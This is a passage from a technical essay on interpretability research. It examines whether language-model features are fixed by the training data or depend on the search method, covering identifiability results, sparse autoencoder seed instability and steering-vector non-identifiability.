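log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models, so the right sides must be equal too:

f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

There is one such equation for each token y. If f(x) has m entries, take m tokens and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix L, and the corresponding differences in the second model the columns of L′. The m equations then become

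L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x)

If L and L′ are invertible, this gives f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every text.

L and L′ are invertible if the token differences point in enough different directions to span the whole space, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least m + 1 tokens, where m is the number of entries in each vector. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with 768 entries, so it has more than enough tokens.

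A model learns its next-token probabilities from the training data. If two models both learned the true probability of every next token, they would make the same predictions, and the training data would have determined f up to the choice of A. This argument doesn't depend on the seed or on the architecture that computes f.

Suppose again that French text puts 2 into the first entry of a two-dimensional vector and a question puts 1 into the second. The vocabulary consists of a full stop, "le" and a question mark.

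| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors for ".", "le" and "?" | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, −1), (0, 1) |
| French statement | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| English question | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| French question | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Scores after a French question | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Angle between "French" and "question" | 90° | 45° |
| Weights that read off "French" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

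After a French question, both models give "le" a probability of 0.67, the question mark 0.24 and the full stop 0.09. With the full stop as the reference token, L is the identity matrix and L′ has the columns (1, −1) and (0, 1). The formula then gives the A that turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). This A sends (2, 1) to (3, 1), as required.

If a linear function can read something from one model, another linear function can read it from the other. In the first model, the first entry exceeds 1 for French texts but not for English ones. In the second model, the first entry minus the second exceeds 1 only for French texts. Parallel differences are also preserved, since within each model, turning a statement into a question moves French and English texts by the same vector. Angles and lengths are not preserved. The directions for "French" and "question" are at right angles in one model and at 45 degrees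 in the other, so a right angle between two directions can't by itself show that the two concepts are separate in the data. Unlike a rotation, A can also change an SAE's loss, because it stretches some directions more than others.

Diversity also implies that the model uses every direction in this layer, so a direction here can't be only a feature of the dataset. Because the token differences span the space, moving f(x) along any direction changes the probability of some token.

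### When the conditions fail

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models with equal predictions whose vectors differ in size or whose token vectors leave part of the space unused. Suppose we add a third entry to the vectors of the first model in the table and set it to zero in every token vector. In the vector for a text, this entry could record anything, such as whether the text mentions the sea, without affecting any probability. It could be any nonlinear function of the text, so it need not be linearly related to anything in the second model.

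Marconato and colleagues therefore project the text vectors and the token differences onto the subspaces that affect the model's output. They call the dimension of these subspaces the model's effective complexity, which is 2 in the example. Two models make the same predictions exactly when their effective complexities are equal and a compatible pair of invertible linear maps, one for texts and one for tokens, connects their projected vectors. So a model's predictions determine the projected vectors up to a linear map and don't constrain the rest of each vector.

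The paper's title refers to properties that hold in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. For example, when a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", the model gives some probability to "yes" and some to "no". In some models, a linear function of the text's vector, which is computed before the question appears, predicts these probabilities. If that function has the weights W in the first model, then the weights WA⁻¹ give the same predictions in the second, because WA⁻¹f′(x) = Wf(x). Without diversity, the argument still works if the relevant directions lie in the part of the space that affects the output.

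The authors also translate a well-known geometric pattern into a statement about probabilities. The difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest", within the part that matters, exactly when

log p(easy|x) − log p(easiest|x) = β(log p(lucky|x) − log p(luckiest|x))

for every text x, with a single nonzero number β. Nothing in this equation refers to vectors. If it holds for the English language, then any model that predicts English perfectly has the parallel differences, and if it doesn't hold, no such model has them. I think this is the clearest case of a feature's geometry belonging to the text.

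The same paper also describes a pattern that the theorem doesn't explain. Researchers regularly see parallels in the usual plots of a model's main directions of variation. Large distortions in the free part of the space would dominate these plots and hide the parallels. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the chosen dimension may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or the training algorithm favours some of the permitted models over others. If the training algorithm favours some models, the data alone do not determine the whole geometry.

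### From word counts to circles

The theorem doesn't tell us what a representation will look like. More specific predictions come from the study of word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one vector and learn only from how often words occur near one another. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j share a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ the overall probability of word i. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the matrix

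Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of M is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. Training gives each word a vector, and the dot products of these vectors approximate M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. Only rotations and reflections preserve all dot products, so in this simple setting the text also determines the angles and lengths that the identifiability theorem leaves undetermined.

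This explains why the arithmetic with "king" and "queen" works. Suppose that for every other word, such as "throne" or "beard", replacing "man" with "king" changes the entry in M by the same amount as replacing "woman" with "queen". Then the four rows of M satisfy king − man = queen − woman. Each word's vector is a linear function of its row, so the vectors satisfy the same equation.

Karkada and colleagues apply this approach to words that lie along a continuum, such as months or years. Take the four seasons, and suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. To centre the vectors on zero, subtract the row average, 0.55, which leaves 0.45, −0.05 and −0.35. The following vectors have these dot products, up to rounding:

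| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (0.63, 0, 0.22) |
| Spring | (0, 0.63, −0.22) |
| Summer | (−0.63, 0, 0.22) |
| Autumn | (0, −0.63, −0.22) |

The first two entries arrange the seasons in order around a circle, and the third bends the circle into a saddle. The circle results from a symmetry in the counts, which depend only on how far apart two seasons are. For month number n, the same reasoning gives pairs of entries aₖcos(2πkn/12) and aₖsin(2πkn/12), with k = 1, 2 and so on. The Fourier transform of the co-occurrence curve determines each aₖ. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. A linear function can recover the date from this curve, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise.

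Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how well the prediction fit the names of the months, using 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The average co-occurrence for each distance between months explained 87 per cent of the variation between pairs. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the learned ones, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months.

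The same group extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's 371 chorales, moving all the chords to another key, or inverting them so that major and minor swap, has little effect on which chords occur near one another. Averaging the entries of M that these symmetries would make equal still explained 82 per cent of the variation among 24 chords. The resulting prediction matched the learned chord vectors with an average cosine of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a network trained on chord sequences, the average cosine was 0.91. But here Storan and colleagues used the network's own activations in place of the counts, so the match confirms the shape but does not show that it comes from the training data.

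The theory fit stars and other celestial objects less closely. Five of the seven language models that Storan and colleagues examined had the waves the theory predicts for points on a sphere. To trace the pattern to text, they trained embeddings on four astronomy books totaling about 131,000 tokens. The vectors matched the objects' true positions in the sky with an average cosine of 0.55, which is about what the theory predicts for so little text.

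Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occur together. Embeddings of moderate dimension still arranged the months in a circle. The researchers attribute this to the effect of the time of year on many other words. If "snow" occurs more often near "January" than near "July", for instance, it carries some of the same information as the deleted sentences. The circle therefore depends on the text as a whole, and deleting a feature's most obvious source from the training data may not delete the feature.

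These calculations are exact only for simple word embeddings. Language models contain similar shapes, which suggests that counts of word pairs influence their representations too, but a transformer could learn the same circle in another way. Most features that researchers look for also depend on context, which a single vector per word can't represent.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Another line of work predicts how a model should represent all of the preceding text. Suppose a hidden process with two states, 1 and 2, generates a sequence of letters. State 1 produces "a" with probability 0.8, state 2 produces "a" with probability 0.2, and each produces "b" otherwise. After each letter, the process switches state with probability 0.1.

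An ideal predictor needs only the probability that the process is now in state 1, called its belief, not the whole sequence. The belief starts at 0.5. After an "a", Bayes' rule raises it to 0.8, and allowing for a possible switch brings it to 0.74. The probability that the next letter is "a" is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Another "a" would raise the belief to 0.84, while a "b" would lower it to 0.43. The process alone determines these numbers, so we can calculate them before training any network.

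Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether transformers represent such beliefs. They trained a transformer to predict the output of a process with three hidden states, where each belief was a point in a triangle and the possible beliefs formed a fractal. When they fitted a linear map from the transformer's residual stream to the beliefs, the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. In another process, several beliefs led to the same probabilities for the next token, yet the activations of all the layers together still distinguished them. These distinctions matter for later tokens, but the identifiability theorem doesn't predict that the model will represent them, since it covers only what the next token requires.

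This is strong evidence that the data can determine a representation's geometry, because the researchers derived the fractal from the process rather than from the network. But a fitted linear map shows only that the beliefs are present in the activations, not that the network uses them. The hidden process behind ordinary text is also unknown, so nobody can calculate the corresponding shape for a large language model.

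### Nearly equal predictions

Real models never make exactly equal predictions, and the theorem's conclusion can fail completely when predictions are only very close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows this with roughly the following construction. In one model, four token vectors lie around a circle in the order a, b, c, d, and each text lies near the token that should follow it. A second model is built the same way, but with the order a, c, b, d. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As the token vectors are made longer, both models become more certain of the right token, and the differences between their probabilities for the other tokens become negligible.

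As the researchers lengthened the vectors from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of two such models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the models' representations, which is 1 if a linear map connects them perfectly, stayed at about 0.001.

Two training runs can reach almost the same loss but learn different representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, they lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between the representations was only 0.55. However, the two classifiers' predictions were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1, and two dimensions leave little room to arrange the classes. On a simpler synthetic task, networks with wider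 hidden layers learned more similar representations.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence weights each error by the token's probability, so large changes in the scores of improbable tokens cost almost nothing. In a later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared the scores themselves, giving every token equal weight. If d is the root mean squared distance between two models' scores, then

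correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where m is the dimension of the representations and μ is the variance of the first model's scores along the weakest of their m directions. Models with similar scores must therefore have similar representations.

The divergence limits d only very loosely. If no token has a probability below τ, then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that d² is below about 23,000.

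The same researchers trained student networks to copy a teacher. On a synthetic task, all the students classified 99.9 per cent of the examples correctly. The representations of students that minimised the divergence had a correlation of 0.58 with the teacher's, compared with 0.999 for students that matched its scores. On images of birds, the teacher's representation linearly encoded attributes such as crest colour, but a linear classifier could recover these only slightly better than chance from students trained on the divergence. This is a problem for the data view because language models train on cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence only by a constant that the model can't affect. But the experiments used small networks and few labels, so they don't show how much a large language model's representations can vary in practice.

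A finite amount of text also limits how far the data can determine a model's features. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe a representation as a sum of attribute directions plus noise. The input alone determines which attributes apply, but their directions and strengths also depend on the model. They tested this on common English words, comparing language models with text-embedding models. More frequent words had more similar neighbours across models, and the differences shrank roughly with the square root of the frequency. At that rate, a word 100 times as frequent has a tenth of the noise. Features of rare subjects may therefore depend more on the particular model, even if the data determine those of common ones.

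### The layers before the last

The theorem covers only the last layer, because the scores do not depend linearly on the vectors of earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layer's representations correlated much more strongly across the models than those of three earlier layers.

Nelson and colleagues proved an approximate result for earlier layers. Suppose that the layers after a given layer stretch or shrink the distance between nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two runs with the same outputs then have the same representation at that layer, up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The match is exact when L is 0, but even L = 0.01 makes the square root about 0.14. They acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test in real networks.

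They also measured the agreement between two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best linear map, the average error was 13 per cent of the representation's diameter. For two pairs of image models, the errors were 4 and 5 per cent. But a linear map aligns whole spaces and doesn't show which directions are features. Nelson and colleagues tried to find matching axes with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. For Pythia, the best rotation gave a better match than reordering the coordinates, and independent component analysis achieved only a quarter of that improvement.

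Two networks can also compute the same function through different intermediate steps, and no theorem about outputs can rule this out. Suppose a network has to compute whether an odd number of three switches are on. It can first compute whether exactly one of switches 1 and 2 is on, and then combine the result with switch 3. A second network can start with switches 2 and 3, and then combine the result with switch 1. Both networks give the same output for every setting, but the first network's intermediate result can't be written as a linear function of the switches and the second network's intermediate result. Nelson and colleagues' result doesn't apply because the last step doesn't preserve distances, since it maps different intermediate states to the same output.

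The data view could still be right about such a network if training always led to the same order of steps. But both orders fit the examples equally well, so the explanation would have to include how training searches for a solution.

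## The view that features are products of the method used to find them

According to the third view, neither the weights nor the training data contain a single correct list of features. Two networks can reach the same output through different intermediate steps, and researchers can divide up a single network in different ways. On this view, a decomposition can only be better or worse for some purpose, such as predicting what a model will do. The view mainly addresses the search question, predicting that different searches will produce different features even when the model and the text stay the same.

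### The case against a complete list

Considerable evidence supports the claim that language models represent some features as directions. Critics accept this claim but doubt the much stronger hypothesis that a model's whole computation consists of such features, each with a meaning that a person could state in isolation. If that hypothesis were true, researchers could in principle list all of a model's features and check whether any were dangerous.

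One argument for this view is that concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" could be one feature or a family of features for different breeds, and no fact about dogs makes either choice correct. A larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, but there is no reason to expect the divisions to converge on a correct set. In the extreme case, an SAE with one latent for every activation it was given would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

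A model may also have what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit knowledge, which is not represented anywhere in the model. For example, a chess program may choose one move over another because it scored higher in a search through thousands of later positions. The program represents the chosen move, but may have no internal value that represents the reason for it. Bacteria behave in ways that promote their own reproduction without representing that goal. A model could pursue a goal in the same way, and a complete list of its directions would then omit that goal.

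Other internal values may be explicit but have no meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count that corresponds to nothing in its input or output. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the passages that activate it most, and this method would not reveal that a latent was keeping such a count. It can also mislead them about latents that do relate to the text. In small models, for example, some latents track whether a noun is singular or plural when the model processes a relative clause, but their top passages suggest something more specific.

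These arguments cast doubt on a complete list of features, but they don't show that all decompositions are equally good. Some descriptions of small networks trained on arithmetic have turned out to be wrong. One such network adds numbers as on a clock face, using their sines and cosines. Researchers first described its feed-forward layer as multiplying these values. A later hypothesis was that the layer approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4, whose difference is xy. Further analysis showed that it approximates a trigonometric integral that has the right value. All three accounts fit the network's outputs, but they describe different computations.

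Even when researchers know the real steps a network takes, another description may be more useful. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, and test one input from each class. A latent for red squares can pick out such a class for a network that handles colour and shape separately, if researchers confirm that the network treats all red squares alike. For facts that a model has memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays, one feature per fact may be the right level of detail. On this moderate version of the view, researchers choose a decomposition to suit their purpose, but whether it predicts the network's behaviour still depends on the network.

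### The same model and text with a different seed

If an SAE discovers the features that a model really has, its random starting values should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, and changed only the random seed.

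They mainly used TopK SAEs, a common variant without a sparsity penalty. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly chooses how many latents are active.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair those of one SAE with those of another. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents C and D in the other SAE, while latent B has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Both A and B are closest to C, but the algorithm pairs A with D and B with C, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. They computed one pairing from the encoder vectors and another from the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings joined the same two latents, with a similarity of at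 least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Matching each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same result, so the one-to-one pairing does not explain the low overlap.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in an SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5 per cent accuracy whether a passage activated it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, and the description of that latent did little better than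 chance. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have learned about the feature.

The overlap also depended on the researchers' settings. It fell when they enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active latents, and rose when they trained for longer. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent agreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the SAE's loss. At a local minimum, no small adjustment improves the SAE, and the starting weights determine which minimum training reaches.

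"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. The experiment is strong evidence that the list is incomplete, since each run misses meaningful latents that another run finds. It is weaker evidence about which features the model uses, because matching latents between runs doesn't test what the model does with them.

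### What the unstable latents contain

To find out how much the unmatched latents matter, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder direction, again with a threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The stable share is higher than the 42 per cent for Pythia, but the criterion is looser because it ignores the encoder.

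The researchers then removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency (4 × 0.18 = 0.72). Even so, removing the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, whereas removing the stable ones damaged both.

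Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with reliable automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "wr", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer".

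Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that when a latent fails to reappear in other SAEs, those SAEs may be covering the same region of activation space with different directions. They illustrate this with artificial activations built from 100 features they chose in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features point in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs agreed fairly well on where the plane was.

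Simple geometry shows how this can happen. Three latents in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can rebuild any vector in it, because the vector always lies between two of them and is a sum of positive multiples of those two. If we turn all three latents by the same angle, they work just as well. We therefore can't use reconstruction error to determine which set is right, and the set we get depends on the random seed.

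The 20 features in the plane nevertheless exist, since the researchers put them there. They also partly recovered these features by taking activations on which just one unstable latent was active, subtracting the contribution of the stable latents and clustering the remainders. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's latents were. Unstable latents can therefore occur when a correct list of features exists but the SAE has failed to find it.

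GPT-2's unstable latents may arise in the same way, but this is less certain. The main dimensions of the unstable directions in one SAE also accounted for most of the unstable directions in the others. But these directions spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the stream's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59 per cent of a random vector's squared length, so this agreement is less striking than the recovery of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as one possible cause and do not claim it explains every unstable latent.

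They also compared several types of SAE on the same layer. In the table below, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
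| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The SAE types that reconstruct activations better are less repeatable, but this trade-off can be avoided. When the researchers pooled latents from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Enlarging the dictionary did not always increase the share of unstable latents. As it grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22 to 9 per cent in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 per cent in a layer of Pythia-160M.

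Another result counts against the strongest version of the method view. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although a language model could still describe many of the remaining latents well. The repeatability of latents in the trained model must therefore depend partly on what the model learned, since SAE training does not produce repeatable latents from just any activations.

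### Whether more data would help

An SAE might also be unreliable because it was trained on too little text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared features. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

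| Tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE, ReLU | Shared, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Reconstruction improved far less over the same range. A standard score measures how much of the model's performance remains when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. For BatchTopK SAEs, this score was on average only 0.7 percentage points lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would therefore stop training long before the latents had settled.

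The comparison doesn't show how well two large SAEs with different seeds would agree, because every SAE it compares with the single reference has a smaller budget. The SAEs may even have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Gerasimov and colleagues did vary the seed while increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

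Ghosh and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of it. More data brings the measured loss closer to its true average, but the theorem requires training to reach the lowest possible loss, which Paulo and Belrose's local minima may prevent. It also requires every dictionary with the lowest loss to contain the same latents, which contradicts the method view.

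### What each type of SAE can find

Some differences between searches come from the type of encoder used rather than from chance. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each type of encoder can detect only concepts with a certain shape. A ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, that is, everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activations form three clusters along a line, at −1, 0 and 1. Any ReLU latent that is active at 0 is also active at −1 or 1, so none can pick out the middle cluster alone.

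Competition between TopK latents divides the space into wedges, which works well if each concept has its own range of angles. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts need only one dimension and others need many.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters. No latent in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs responded selectively to a cluster that a straight line could not separate from the others, and TopK struggled with such clusters too. TopK also reconstructed clusters poorly when they had more dimensions than k. The researchers then designed SpaDE, an encoder that measures the distance between an activation and a set of learned points. This lets a latent respond only near its own point, and SpaDE found both the separable and the inseparable clusters. The older types showed similar weaknesses on a small transformer trained on formal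 languages and on an image model. Hindupur and colleagues doubt that any one type will be best for all data unless its design accounts for how concepts are arranged in the data.

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose the dictionary contains the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and also of the last two when each is multiplied by about 0.71. Both sums use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same reconstruction loss with either.

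Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that some dictionaries always allow such alternatives. They also gave a condition that nearly rules them out. Let D be the matrix of decoder directions and z a list of latent activations with few nonzero entries. The condition is that, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If two different lists gave the same activation, their difference would be a nonzero z with Dz = 0, and the left inequality would fail. Classical theory requires the condition to hold for every combination of a given number of latents, which is impractical to check in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They modified the TopK SAE accordingly, for example by allowing negative activations so that one latent can represent two opposite directions. The new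 version was more stable and had lower reconstruction error. At least some of the instability therefore comes from correctable flaws in SAE design.

### Steering vectors and their effects

Researchers can also look for a feature by finding a vector that changes the model's behaviour. To steer a model towards formal language, they might add the contrastive direction between formal and informal prompts to the residual stream while the model writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even if the text becomes more formal, this doesn't show that the vector is the model's own direction for formality, because many other vectors would have the same effect.

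Adding a steering vector v to the stream with a small strength α shifts the output scores by about αJv, where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that describes how fast each score changes with each entry of the stream. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, and v + n steers the model just as v does. Suppose that a model's only output is the sum of two entries of the stream, so that J = (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises the output by 1, and so does adding (0, 1), which is at right angles to it. Measuring the output therefore cannot show which of the two vectors represents the concept.

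Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to it and used classifiers to score the trait in texts steered with and without this addition. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. Over ten random vectors for each trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

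Some effects were larger. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random vectors for each trait, the average effect for sentiment was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

The paper's measurements of the output scores show a larger gap between the theory and the experiment. A perpendicular vector of the same length as v changed the scores for the next token by between 54 and 105 per cent as much as the steering did. A vector with Jn = 0 would not have changed them at all. So the random vectors did affect the output, but mostly in ways that the trait classifiers don't measure. The paper estimates how many directions the model ignores from the variation in its activations over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions, even if the later layers use more, and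 the paper acknowledges that the estimate was not checked against J.

They also compared each contrastive direction with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions led to similar scores. This could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither vector changed the score much.

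The experiments support only the claim that a trait score alone can't single out one direction, which is narrower than the claim the theory supports. This still limits what we can learn about which directions the model uses. If changing the activations along a direction changes the model's behaviour, the model is sensitive to that direction, but it may normally represent the property along another one.

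### An unreliable instrument and what it measures

Defenders of real features can reply that features could exist even if the methods used to find them are poor, just as temperature exists even when thermometers disagree. In the artificial activations with 20 features in a plane, for example, the SAEs disagreed about features that were certainly there. But to make this reply convincing for language models, they need evidence that better methods converge on the same features.

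Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs can already reach high agreement. In TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations, matched latents had an average similarity of about 0.80. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent than it seems to, because an average can be high even when many pairs match poorly. If 60 per cent of pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.8.

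Song and colleagues also generated artificial data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. But on real activations, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more repeatable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This may be because Song and colleagues gave their TopK SAEs the correct number of features and the correct k, which nobody knows for a language model.

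Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more ambitious reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set of M, which they call atomic features. If every combination of K features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer than M entries can describe them all exactly only by using at least 2K entries on some inputs. For example, someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could invent a single word for both, but to describe a tree on its own they would need that word and another meaning "without the pavement".

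Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M. Under some further conditions, Peng and colleagues prove that a smaller SAE will still recover the most common atomic features, and that a larger one will also recover rarer ones. SAEs of different sizes would then produce different lists even though the underlying features were the same. The theory also predicts that if a broad latent splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, it should return as the dictionary grows further.

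They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Some broad latents also disappeared and returned as predicted. SAEs trained on different texts shared many latents too. These results are hard to explain if SAEs divide up activations arbitrarily, but they come from embedding models, and activations inside a language model may have a different structure.

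The theory also requires every combination of features to occur, but many never do. For example, nothing is both entirely red and entirely blue. The coloured shapes in the earlier example break this condition, and there the SAE's loss favours latents for whole objects over the colours and shapes that the model uses. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering the true features, but the coloured shapes show why it isn't sufficient. SAEs with different seeds could all learn the same four latents for whole objects and so all miss the features that the model uses.

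## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same features

If the training data determine a model's features, two models trained on the same text from different random seeds should have the same features. To check this, researchers must compare models whose coordinates are unrelated. They have several methods for doing so, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

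### Ways to compare two models

Every comparison starts by running the same texts through both models. The simplest one correlates a single neuron's activations across the texts with those of every neuron in the other model and takes the highest correlation. It can miss a feature that either model spreads over several neurons, as happens in superposition.

Another approach is to train an SAE on each model and match the latents. The latents' directions belong to different coordinate systems, so researchers have to either align the two spaces or compare the texts that activate each latent. If a latent has no match, the other model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed it.

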